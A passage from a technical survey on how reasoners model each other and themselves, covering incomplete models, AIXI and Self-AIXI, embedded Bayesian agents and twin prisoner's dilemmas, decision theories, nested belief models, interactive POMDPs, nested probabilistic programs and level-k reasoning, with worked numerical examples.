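The guarantee is limited because it only compares a player's strategy with the best one available from the current position. If the punishment is real and Bob triggers it, nothing he does afterwards matters, so anything he does counts as a best response. The players also learn little about situations they never reach, so they may react badly to a move that nobody has made before.

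### Hypotheses that leave things out

All of these results require at least one hypothesis in a player's prior to assign a probability to everything the opponent might do. Another proposal drops this requirement by using incomplete models, which only rule out some possibilities. For example, Ann might suspect that Bob never shows the same side three times in a row, but have no view about what else he does. After two heads in a row, she can expect tails even if Bob's program is too complicated for her to simulate.

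Formally, an incomplete model is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Ann can no longer maximise her expected payoff, because different distributions in the set give different expectations. Under the proposal, she instead minimises her greatest possible regret. Her regret under a distribution is the difference between the payoff she expects and the most she could have expected if she had known that distribution.

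In matching pennies, suppose Ann knows nothing about Bob and shows heads with probability *p*. If Bob is certain to show tails, she wins with probability 1 − *p* but could have won for sure by showing tails, so her regret is *p*. If he is certain to show heads, her regret is 1 − *p*. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when *p* is ½. Minimizing it is a positive reason for Ann to play fifty-fifty, which she lacked under both the classical theory of equilibrium and the reflective oracle.

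Maximising the worst-case payoff would give the same answer here, but it works badly for learning. Suppose Ann repeatedly chooses between several slot machines, and one has paid well so far. Its next payout could still be nothing, so its worst case is no better than the others'. If she instead minimises regret and assumes that each machine's odds stay the same, she has a reason to test the machines and return to the good one.

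Incomplete models would also help with anything else too complicated for a reasoner to simulate, and they do not require players to share an oracle. However, the plan that minimises regret at the start may differ from what Ann would choose if she minimised regret again after each observation, so she has to choose her whole strategy in advance. The proposal also included no counterpart to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, leaving open whether players who reason this way converge to a Nash equilibrium and whether they can do so with realistic computing power.

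## Reasoners that predict themselves along with everyone else

The learners described so far predict everyone but themselves, and each chooses its moves as if it were outside the world it predicts. This separation is especially clear in AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of ideal general intelligence.

### AIXI and its environment

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns a percept consisting of an observation and a reward. A hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads the history and the latest action, then gives probabilities for the next percept. AIXI considers every such program. A hypothesis whose shortest description is *K* bits long starts with weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes's rule after each percept, then takes the first action of the best plan for the whole future.

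AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI's choices. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so AIXI has no grain of truth about other AIXIs. Giving the programs a reflective oracle solves that problem, but the agent still treats its actions as inputs to the world from outside. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who doesn't need to worry that the game will alter their brain.

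Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's essay *Embedded Agency* focuses much of its criticism on this separation. Real agents are part of the world they reason about. The world can damage or rewrite the machinery they think with, and it is larger than they are, so they can't calculate everything that happens in it. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its actions but never predicts them.

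Having AIXI predict the whole sequence, including its own actions, creates a new problem when its hypotheses are ordinary programs, because the sequence then contains choices that no program can calculate. Wyeth and Hutter showed that such a predictor can fail to learn for some sequences of actions, but they don't know whether AIXI would ever take those actions.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces most of AIXI's planning with prediction of its own behaviour. It has one set of beliefs about the environment and another about which strategy it is itself following. It chooses an action in three steps:

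1. For each possible action, predict the next percept.
2. Predict the rewards that would follow if it then behaved as it expects itself to behave.
3. Take the action with the highest expected total.

At first, Self-AIXI plans one step ahead. Because it observes its own choices, it learns to expect that it will also plan one step ahead next time. Planning one step ahead with that expectation amounts to planning two steps ahead, and the planning depth keeps growing in the same way. Catt and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, Self-AIXI acts as well as AIXI in the long run.

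The first assumption is that Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself give some weight to the strategy it actually follows. This is the grain of truth problem for a single agent, because the strategy depends on the same beliefs that must include it. Catt and colleagues gave no example of beliefs that meet this condition. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs meet it, and Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues independently did the same in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

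The second assumption concerns actions the agent wouldn't normally take. Roughly, the agent must not expect itself to behave much worse after such an action than after its usual ones. Wyeth objects that this nearly assumes the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent that wants to swim from one island to another. The agent swims well, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent gives itself only a 40% chance of choosing to swim, it values jumping at 0.4, so it stays put. It would certainly have swum once in the water, but it never finds this out. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim.

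Meulemans and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is not confined to odd sets of hypotheses, as Catt and colleagues had conjectured. For any fixed number of steps that the agent looks ahead, there is a computable environment in which it never learns to act optimally. This can happen even with a grain of truth and a prior that favours short programs, though the proof depends on a particular choice of programming language to determine which programs are short. The agent does converge if it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

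### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI models itself, but it uses its actions to update only its beliefs about its own strategy, and its percepts to update only its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two sets of beliefs. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe and gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. They call an agent with such hypotheses an embedded Bayesian agent. It updates on its own action as soon as it acts, and this can change its beliefs about anything else in the universe.

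Such an update is useful if the universe contains similar agents. Two AI systems may be copies of one model, two animals may share genes, and two strangers may have found the same solution to the same problem. If Ann thinks that Bob may reason as she does, her decision to cooperate is some evidence that he will cooperate too. Nothing passes between them, and in each universe Ann considers, the players choose independently given the history. Her move is evidence about his only because she is unsure which universe she is in.

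To choose a move, Ann considers each one available and works out what she would expect if she learned that she had made it. Bayes's rule can't update on something with probability zero, so her beliefs must give every finite history a probability above zero, a condition called a "grain of uncertainty". Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

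### How similar a twin has to be

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Mutual cooperation again pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Let *c* be the probability Ann gives to Bob's cooperating if she learns that she has cooperated, and *d* the probability she gives to it if she learns that she has defected. Cooperating is then worth 2*c* to her, and defecting is worth 3*d* + (1 − *d*), or 1 + 2*d*. She should cooperate if

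*c* − *d* > ½.

If both players are equally likely to cooperate, *c* − *d* is the correlation between their moves, so cooperation is the better choice when the correlation is above one half.

For example, suppose half of all strategies cooperate in the first round. Ann assigns probability α to Bob being an exact copy of her, and probability 1 − α to his strategy being an independent draw from the same population.

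| Probability that Bob is a copy (α) | *c* | *d* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| **0.4** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **0.5** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **0.6** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The difference between *c* and *d* is α, whatever share of strategies cooperate. Ann needs to be more than 50% confident that Bob is a copy, but unlike FairBot, she doesn't need to see his code.

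Meulemans and colleagues show how players can reach that confidence through repeated play. Two embedded agents with the same prior play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. They are copies, but neither knows this. Suppose that α starts at 10%, that 5% of strategies defect for as long as the other player does, and that half of the remaining strategies still defecting switch to cooperation in each round. At first both players defect. Each round of matching moves raises Ann's probability that the other player is a copy, because a copy was certain to match her and a stranger might not have.

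| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Strategies that would have defected every time | Ann's belief that Bob is a copy | Ann's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| **1** | 52.5% | 17% | Defect |
| **2** | 28.8% | 28% | Defect |
| **3** | 16.9% | 40% | Defect |
| **4** | 10.9% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

Bob reasons identically, so both cooperate from the fifth round on and become more confident with every further match. If α had started at 4%, it would never have risen above about 45%, because the strategies that defect forever would have matched Ann's moves just as well as a copy. Both players would then have defected forever. So whether two identical agents cooperate can depend on a small difference in their prior.

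### Embedded equilibria

Nash equilibrium is a questionable test for exact copies, since one copy can't change its strategy without the other changing too. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives, drawing on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's work on equilibria between players whose choices depend on each other.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's strategy is best according to that player's own beliefs about the universe, with the player's own action counted as evidence. Those beliefs must also give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens.

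The second condition doesn't constrain beliefs about events that have probability zero. If Ann is certain to cooperate, Bayes's rule doesn't determine her belief about what Bob would do if she defected. The definition therefore takes that belief to be the limit of the beliefs she would hold if she were less certain. Suppose Ann at first gives probability 0.99 to both cooperating and 0.01 to both defecting, then 0.999 and 0.001, and so on. At every stage, she is certain that Bob defects if she does. She still believes this in the limit, so she prefers to cooperate, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the small probability had instead gone to "Ann defects and Bob cooperates", she would have preferred to defect. Ann never defects in the equilibrium, so she can't find out which belief is right.

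An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by having all the players judge a change of move using the same probability distribution. The distribution is over the universes consistent with a known relation between the players, such as being copies or close relatives of each other.

| | What Ann assumes about Bob if she changes her move | Can it include mutual cooperation in one round? |
|---|---|---|
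| **Nash equilibrium** | He keeps his strategy | No |
| **Subjective embedded equilibrium** | Whatever her own beliefs imply | Yes |
| **Embedded equilibrium** | Whatever the shared rule implies | Yes, if the rule makes their moves similar enough |

A Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under the rule that players' strategies are independent. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium produces.

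### When embedded agents converge

Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. After some finite time, embedded agents are very likely to be playing close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided that:

- The same game repeats forever, and all players see every move and know their own payoffs.
- Every player always makes the best move according to their own beliefs about the universe.
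- Every player's beliefs have a grain of uncertainty.
- Every player's prior has a grain of truth about the actual universe, which includes that player.

The last condition is harder to meet than the ordinary version. An environment stays the same whatever Ann believes about it, but changing her prior may change her strategy, which changes the universe that her prior has to include. If all the players also have identical beliefs about the universe, play comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

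The theorem guarantees much less if the players must also learn their payoffs, because a dogmatic prior can again keep a player from ever testing alternatives to its usual behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic strategies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs, so the concept rules out almost nothing in this case.

They meet the grain of truth condition in two ways. The first extends the reflective oracle from environments to universes. The second uses a new oracle that answers questions about a predictor, such as "after this history, does the predictor give the next symbol a probability above 0.3?" The predictor is a weighted mixture of all programs that consult this same oracle, so it predicts agents that use its own predictions. The predictor leaves out the probability lost when a program never halts, whereas a reflective oracle can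 assign that probability arbitrarily. The second approach requires all the agents to have the same prior and limits how many questions each can ask per action, so none can plan for an infinite future.

Both constructions still require every agent to use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues list this as a limitation of the theory, and add that no computer could run their agents. They see a practical counterpart in AI models that predict both observations and their own actions. Such a model predicts without simulating an endless chain of other predictors. But it will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the theory's benefit would remain without one.

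### Why a short description favours similar agents

In the repeated example, the 10% prior for "Bob is a copy" was a free choice. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior like AIXI's, which favours short descriptions, supports giving that hypothesis a large weight. If describing one agent takes about 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two identical agents takes little more, because the description can use the same program twice. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits.

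They measure the similarity between an agent's strategy and its environment, which may include other agents, by how much more weight the prior gives the pair than it would if the two were independent. Suppose Ann's prior gives a strategy a weight of 1%, and α is 10%. The universe where both players use that strategy has weight 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01², or 0.00109, compared with 0.0001 if their strategies were independent. The ratio is 10.9, which is about 3.4 bits of similarity. In that universe, the usual upper limit on Ann's total prediction error is 3.4 bits lower. Averaged over all the universes in her prior, taking similarity into account never makes her predictions worse.

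Their main theorem on this point shows that, whatever the programming language, a prior that favours short descriptions links agents to their environments, and there is no limit to how similar a strategy and an environment can be. The proof puts the same complicated program in both, so describing the two together takes hardly more space than describing one.

It doesn't follow that identical agents will cooperate. A pair of copies takes 1,000 bits to describe and a particular pair of different agents takes 2,000, but there are far more pairs of different agents than pairs of copies. Cooperation depends on the total weight of each group, and the theorem does not show that the copies' share is large enough to produce cooperation in any particular game.

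### Whether a choice is evidence

Embedded Bayesian agents follow a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Causal decision theory considers only what an action would cause. A causal reasoner imagines setting her action from outside, without changing her beliefs about anything the action can't affect.

Causal decision theorists, such as the philosopher David Lewis, have a strong argument for defecting against a twin. Whatever made Bob similar to Ann has already happened, and her choice can't influence his. She gets 1 more by defecting whether he cooperates or defects. A friend who could see Bob's move and cared only about Ann's payoff would want her to defect in either case. Causal decision theorists say that cooperating because it would be good news confuses a sign of a good outcome with a cause of one.

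Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent should imagine its action as set from outside only if it is outside the system it models. Ann's deliberation is an event in her universe and shares a cause with Bob's, so she predicts him less accurately if she ignores the connection. If Bob is an exact copy, the friend's advice also includes an impossible case, in which Ann defects and Bob cooperates. The results favour this side too, since evidential twins get 2 each and causal twins 1 each.

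A causal decision theorist can answer that this compares two kinds of reasoner, while Ann is choosing only a move. If she could choose how both twins reason, causal decision theory would also tell her to make them cooperators, because that choice would affect Bob. The dispute is about whether Ann may hold Bob's move fixed while she considers changing her own. This seems hard to justify if Bob is an exact copy, because Ann knows that their moves cannot differ. The objection is weaker if the two are merely alike, since one could then defect while the other cooperated.

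Evidential reasoning also has risks. If Ann is wrong about the similarity, she cooperates with a defector and gets 0. In the repeated example she would lose this way only once, because one mismatch rules out an exact copy, but in a single round she cannot learn from the mistake. She may also come to believe that merely departing from her routine is evidence that she lives in a bad universe. A similar belief could trap a causal reasoner, but only one who thought the departure itself caused the harm.

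An agent can cooperate with its twin without reasoning evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that must learn how its environment works and gives some weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies its moves. This agent also learns to cooperate with its twin, because it believes that its own cooperation causes the twin to cooperate. That belief is false, but nothing in the history of play contradicts it.

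Under a third option, functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Applying the theory requires working out what would be true if a deterministic program gave an output that it doesn't give, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of this. Meulemans and colleagues get similar behaviour from an agent that is unsure which program it is.

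### Doubting one's own later actions

Wyeth also studies agents that predict their own actions and percepts together, but is more interested in whether such an agent can rely on itself. The proposal ignores limits on computing power, which Wyeth thinks are a separate and much harder problem. It might therefore not describe any real agent, since any agent inside a world with limited computing power is limited too.

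Wyeth's agent uses a reflective oracle to predict the whole sequence. Like Self-AIXI, it chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones. This helps the robot at the nuclear site, which can learn from having misbehaved in a radioactive room that it will probably do so again, and stay out. But an agent that can doubt its later actions may also refuse to jump into the water to reach the other island. It would get there if it planned the whole route in advance, but only by assuming that nothing will interfere with its later choices. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

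Wyeth observes that with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's two sets of beliefs and a single set about the whole sequence give every history the same probability, up to a constant factor. This makes the difference between separate and combined beliefs look smaller, since each kind of agent can learn what the other assumes at the start. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and the agent with combined beliefs can learn that it isn't. The starting assumption can still matter a good deal, as the difference between 4% and 10% did for the twins.

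Wyeth hoped to prove that an agent of this kind acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing the same way. The post now has a note that the theorem is broken, because the proof doesn't account for the fact that the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't usually take, as in the swimming example. Wyeth thinks a cooperative oracle might repair the proof, but doubts the theorem is true as stated.

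Wyeth also leaves open what happens if such an agent reads its own source code. The agent would become almost certain of its next action, and would have to judge every alternative by updating on something it considered nearly impossible. The calculation is always possible, because the agent never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero. But the less likely an alternative becomes, the more its apparent value depends on hypotheses to which the agent otherwise gives almost no weight.

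## Cutting the nesting off at a finite depth

No computer can run the oracles that let reasoners predict their equals. A computable alternative is for each reasoner to model the others as simpler than itself, with fewer layers of belief or weaker reasoning. Ann's model of Bob then contains a cruder model of Ann, which contains a still cruder model of Bob, and the calculation ends after finitely many steps. But Ann will be wrong about some opponents, including those who reason just as she does.

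### Modelling somebody else's mistakes

In a standard possible-worlds model, everyone knows every consequence of what they know. Kurt Konolige illustrated the absurdity of this with two chess programs. The first establishes that the second knows the rules of chess. The rules determine whether White can force a win, so the two conclude that the second program must know the answer and that there is no reason to play.

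*A Deductive Model of Belief* (Konolige, 1983) instead proposes representing a reasoner by a list of basic beliefs, written as sentences, and a set of rules for deriving more. The reasoner believes whatever the rules can derive. The rules must never lead from truths to a falsehood, but they may be too weak to derive everything that follows from the basic beliefs. A longer essay by Konolige on this model is an appendix to *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, 1985).

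One rule for chess calculates a position's value from the values of the positions one move later. It takes the highest value if the player is to move and the lowest if the opponent is. Konolige limits the rule to at most *N* moves ahead. A player with *N* = 2 can then recognise a forced win in two moves but has no belief about who wins from the opening position.

The sentence "Bob believes *p*" refers to a second set of beliefs and rules inside Ann's. Her model of Bob may have weaker rules than her own, and her model of his model of Carol may have weaker rules still. Konolige's "not-so-wise man" puzzle, a relative of the muddy children, shows what this makes possible. A king paints a white spot on the foreheads of three advisers, whom we can call Carol, Bob and Ann, and announces that at least one spot is white. Each adviser sees only the other two spots. Carol says she doesn't know her own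 colour, and then Bob says the same. In the classic puzzle, Ann can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose my spot is black.
2. Bob then sees a white spot on Carol and a black one on me.
3. If Bob's spot were black too, Carol would have seen two black spots and known that hers was white.
4. Carol didn't know, so Bob can conclude that his spot is white.
5. Bob didn't know either, so my spot is white.

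In Konolige's version, Ann replies that she doesn't know her colour but would if Bob were wiser. Her own reasoning is perfect, but she thinks Bob would fail at step 4, so she learns nothing from his answer.

Konolige gives two ways Bob could fail. He may lack the rule for using facts about what other people do *not* believe. He would still agree that Carol would know her colour if she saw two black spots, but he couldn't use her ignorance to rule that case out. Alternatively, he may have the rule but overlook what Carol can see, so he never infers "my spot is white" from "Carol doesn't think my spot is black".

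A standard possible-worlds model can't represent Ann's reply. Every adviser in it reasons perfectly and knows that the others do too, so Bob's answer always reveals Ann's colour. Konolige proves that the deduction model generalises the possible-worlds model. The two yield the same logics of belief if all the reasoners have complete rules, including the reasoners inside other reasoners' models.

In the deduction model, the modeller fixes the rules in advance and the language can't refer to them, so Ann can't wonder which rule Bob lacks or learn it from his mistakes. Reasoners also apply their rules exhaustively, so the model can represent a limit on each line of thought, such as the chess player's two moves, but can only approximate a limit on total thinking time.

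In *A computational model of belief*, Kaplan and Schubert (2000) let Ann predict Bob's beliefs by using her own mind as a model of his. Each reasoner has a "belief machine" that stores facts and returns yes or no for any sentence in finite time. Suppose Bob has seen dark clouds and heard thunder. Ann takes a fresh copy of her machine, enters those two facts and asks whether it will rain. If the machine returns yes, she concludes that Bob believes it will rain.

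Kaplan and Schubert prove that this method never attributes to Bob a belief he lacks if all reasoners have the same kind of machine and that machine meets three conditions. Entering something the machine already believes must not change its beliefs. A finite list of facts must be enough to reproduce any set of beliefs the machine can reach. The order in which facts are entered must not matter when they don't conflict. If the machine concluded "rain" only when it learned of the clouds before the thunder, Ann would need to know the order in which Bob noticed them.

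Here Ann models an equal without an endless regress because the machine covers only the conclusions a reasoner reaches automatically. It does not cover anything that takes Bob deliberate thought, such as a plan to outwit Ann.

### Agents with a model of the other agent

Konolige's reasoners don't assign probabilities or take actions. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts over time without seeing the full state of its world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, revises these probabilities after every observation, and uses them to plan its actions. In an interactive POMDP, the state also includes a model of the other agent.

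Let *S* be the set of physical states. An agent's beliefs are probability distributions of these kinds:

- At level 0, a distribution over *S*.
- At level *l*, a distribution over *S* × *M*<sub>*l*−1</sub>, where *M*<sub>*l*−1</sub> is the set of models of the other agent up to level *l* − 1.

A model of Bob usually consists of a belief and everything else that determines what he does, such as his payoffs and how well he hears. To predict him, Ann solves his decision problem as if it were hers. If he is at level 1, she must first solve his model of her. The recursion stops at level 0, because a level-0 agent treats other agents' actions as random noise in its surroundings. Each level depends only on lower ones, so the modeller can build them from level 0 up, whereas the universal type space required solving an equation with the same set of types on both sides.

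Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. A listener hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Ann and Bob act simultaneously, and neither one's choice affects the other's payoff in that round. But if either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. Each can also hear the other's door creak, with 90% accuracy.

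Suppose Ann is at level 1. She gives the tiger a probability of 0.5 of being on each side and knows that Bob, at level 0, does too. Opening a door would be worth −45 to him on average, so she predicts that he will listen. She will not hear what he hears, but she knows that a growl from the left would raise his probability for "left" to 0.85, and a growl from the right would lower it to 0.15. That gives her the first column of numbers below. Ann then hears a growl from the left and no creak. She multiplies the rows where the tiger is on the left by 0.85 and the others by 0.15, then rescales them to add up to 1. Hearing no creak is equally likely in every row, so it cancels out.

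| Tiger | Bob's probability for "left" | Before Ann hears the growl | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| **Left** | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| **Right** | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| **Right** | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

One growl has led Ann to believe with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and with probability 0.745 that Bob thinks so too.

The second kind of belief improves her predictions. In another example, Ann starts with no idea what Bob believes, then listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. With two moves remaining, she predicts a 96.6% chance that he will listen, a 2.5% chance that he will open the right door and a 0.9% chance that he will open the left. A level-0 agent would still use its fixed estimate of 80% for listening and 10% for each door, so it would put too little trust in the growls it had heard.

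Computation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. If Ann reasons at level *l* and considers *M* models at each level, she has to solve on the order of *M*<sup>*l*</sup> ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, she has about ten problems to solve at level 1 and a thousand at level 3, and even one POMDP is hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation by following a random sample of beliefs at each level instead of all of them. This reduces the number of beliefs to consider but not the number of possible plans.

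### Programs that run inferences inside inferences

A probabilistic program makes random choices, discards the runs that violate a condition, and returns the probabilities of the outcomes among the remaining runs. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman's *Reasoning about Reasoning by Nested Conditioning* (2014) modelled people thinking about each other by putting one such program inside another. Their approach suits meeting problems, where two people want to end up in the same place but can't communicate.

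*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) includes a short program of this kind, which we can describe with Ann and Bob:

1. At depth 0, Bob picks a place according to his preferences.
2. At depth *n*, Ann picks a place according to her preferences, predicts Bob at depth *n* − 1, and keeps only the runs where the two places match.
3. At depth *n*, Bob does the same with Ann at depth *n*.

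Suppose that each would choose a café with probability 60% and a library with probability 40% without considering the other's choice. At depth 1, Ann's runs match at the café with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and at the library with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. She therefore chooses the café with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%.

| Reasoner | Probability of the café |
|---|---|
| **Bob at depth 0** | 60% |
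| **Ann at depth 1** | 69% |
| **Bob at depth 1** | 77% |
| **Ann at depth 2** | 84% |
| **Bob at depth 2** | 88% |

Each layer multiplies the odds by 3/2, so a mild shared preference grows towards certainty. If the two places were equally attractive, the probability would stay at 50% however deeply Ann and Bob reasoned.

The inner inferences in this program don't need to be rescaled into proper probabilities, because the outermost one rescales everything. *Compositional Inference* proves a general rule for removing such inner steps. Most nested programs are more complicated, and software usually estimates their results by sampling. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, showed that the systems then available could produce wrong estimates however long they ran. If every run of Ann's inference relies on a rough estimate of Bob's, the errors may not average out, because the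 average of many noisy ratios is generally not the true ratio. Rainforth identified conditions under which the estimates do converge and designed a method that makes those conditions easier to meet. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) leaves nested queries out of its teaching language, but notes that a correct and efficient version would allow very rich models of people reasoning about each other.

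It was also unclear what such a program means if nothing limits the nesting. In 2022 Yizhou Zhang and Nada Amin gave a semantics for languages that combine nested queries with unrestricted recursion. They approximated a program by cutting it off after a given number of steps, and proved that the approximations converge as the number of steps grows. This gives every program a definite meaning, though a program whose nesting never ends still returns no answer. In 2025 Kartik Chandra and colleagues published memo, a language designed for models of people thinking about each other's thoughts. Its notation makes these models shorter, and it runs them as operations on large arrays, which suit modern hardware.

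The depth can be random instead of fixed. In an example from *Model Checking Probabilistic Operator Precedence Automata* (2024), Bob decides at random whether to think further about Ann or just go to the café he prefers. εGroundedFairBot ended its chain of simulations the same way. The paper translates such programs into machines with finitely many states and a stack, which can track whose reasoning is nested inside whose, and develops a way to check their properties automatically.

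### Types that stop at a finite order

Harsanyi's types always generate an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, because each type has beliefs about types that have beliefs of their own. In *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Kets (2021) stops the hierarchy at any chosen order by limiting which of the other player's types a player can tell apart.

Suppose Bob has four types in matching pennies:

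| Bob's type | What he expects Ann to show | What he thinks Ann expects him to show |
|---|---|---|
| **B1** | Heads | Heads |
| **B2** | Heads | Tails |
| **B3** | Tails | Tails |
| **B4** | Tails | Heads |

If Ann has depth 2, she has beliefs about what Bob will show and what he expects of her, but no higher-order beliefs. She can therefore give a probability to "B1 or B2" and to "B3 or B4", but not to B1 alone. Suppose she is certain that Bob will show heads and is either B1 or B2. Then her second-order belief is that he expects heads from her. She has no third-order belief, because that would require a view about whether he is B1 or B2. Players in the universal type space also had no beliefs about non-measurable sets. Kets uses the same limitation deliberately, to represent thoughts that a player never reaches.

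The modeller can define each depth from the one below, as in an interactive POMDP. The distinctions Ann can make depend on Bob's beliefs, which depend on the distinctions he can make. This isn't circular, because the modeller needs only the distinctions that a depth-1 player makes to separate Bob's types by their first-order beliefs.

Kets proves that every belief hierarchy, finite or infinite, belongs to a type in some space of this kind. Unlike Harsanyi's types, these types have no universal space that contains all the others, so an analyst who wants to know what players might do in every possible situation has to consider every such space.

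### How deeply people reason

Economists have estimated people's depth of reasoning with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In level-*k* models, a level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15.

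In the first round of Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995 as *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, the average guess was about 37 and the median was 33. When the target was half the average, the average guess was 27 and the median was 17, compared with 25 at level 1 and 12.5 at level 2. Newspapers have since run the game with far more players. The average guess in a 1997 *Financial Times* contest was 18.9, so the winning number was 13. When 19,196 readers of the Danish newspaper *Politiken* played in 2005, their average guess was 32.4, so the target was 21.6. Most people in these groups seem to have reasoned for only a few steps, but the number of steps depended on who was playing.

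Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a more flexible model in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004). In level-*k* models, each player expects everyone else to be exactly one level below. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player who thinks *k* steps ahead expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions. The model assumes that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, and Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps fits the results of many games. At that average, the shares are:

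| Steps of reasoning | Share of players |
|---|---|
| **0** | 22% |
| **1** | 33% |
| **2** | 25% |
| **3** | 13% |
| **4 or more** | 7% |

A two-step thinker in the guessing game then expects 40% of the others to guess at random and 60% to guess 33. The expected average is therefore 40 and the best guess is 27, whereas the level-*k* model predicts 22.

A person assigned a low level in these models may still be able to think further. Anyone who guessed 0 in the *Politiken* contest would have lost, even though 0 is the equilibrium. A reader who perfectly understood both the game and the other readers would have guessed about 22 and counted as a level-2 player. Kets accepts that these models describe behaviour well in a range of games, but objects that they don't model beliefs separately from behaviour. This makes it hard to distinguish a player who can't reason further from one who doubts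 that others will.

### Opponents of the same depth

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi concede that their agents may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. In fact, a player who assumes that everyone else is shallower is already wrong about an opponent of equal depth. Suppose that in matching pennies a level-0 player always shows heads, and every other player expects an opponent one level down. Ann wins if the coins match:

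| Level of both players | Ann shows | Bob shows | Whose prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Heads | Tails | Ann's |
| **2** | Tails | Tails | Bob's |
| **3** | Tails | Heads | Ann's |
| **4** | Heads | Heads | Bob's |

At level 5 the cycle starts again. Thinking one step further only changes which of them is wrong.

Repeated play may not correct the mistake. If Ann considers only models of Bob that are shallower than she is, and he is as deep as she is, her prior gives his true model zero probability, so it lacks a "grain of truth". She may still learn to predict him if one of her simpler models happens to behave as he does. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow for this by including models that have no beliefs, such as small machines that react to what they observe. They think Kalai and Lehrer's theorem strongly suggests that such agents can do approximately as well as possible, but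 they leave open whether the theorem applies.

If the cognitive hierarchy model is right about people, a one-step thinker who assumes that a random opponent is shallower is wrong 78% of the time. A three-step thinker is wrong 19% of the time, and a four-step thinker 7%. So the assumption is usually correct for the few people who think furthest ahead. It is always wrong when copies of a single program face each other, because they have the same depth.

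Kets replies more directly that players of limited depth need not think that others reason less deeply than they do. In the example with four types, Ann and Bob can both have depth 2 without either assuming that the other is shallower, because they have no beliefs at the third order. One of them must still be wrong if both make definite predictions in matching pennies, but in the meeting problem each could correctly expect the other at the café. Kets points out that theorists can use this approach to extend equilibrium concepts to players of limited depth. But it doesn't explain how players come to have correct beliefs. Level-*k* models try to explain this by deriving each level's expectations from the level below.

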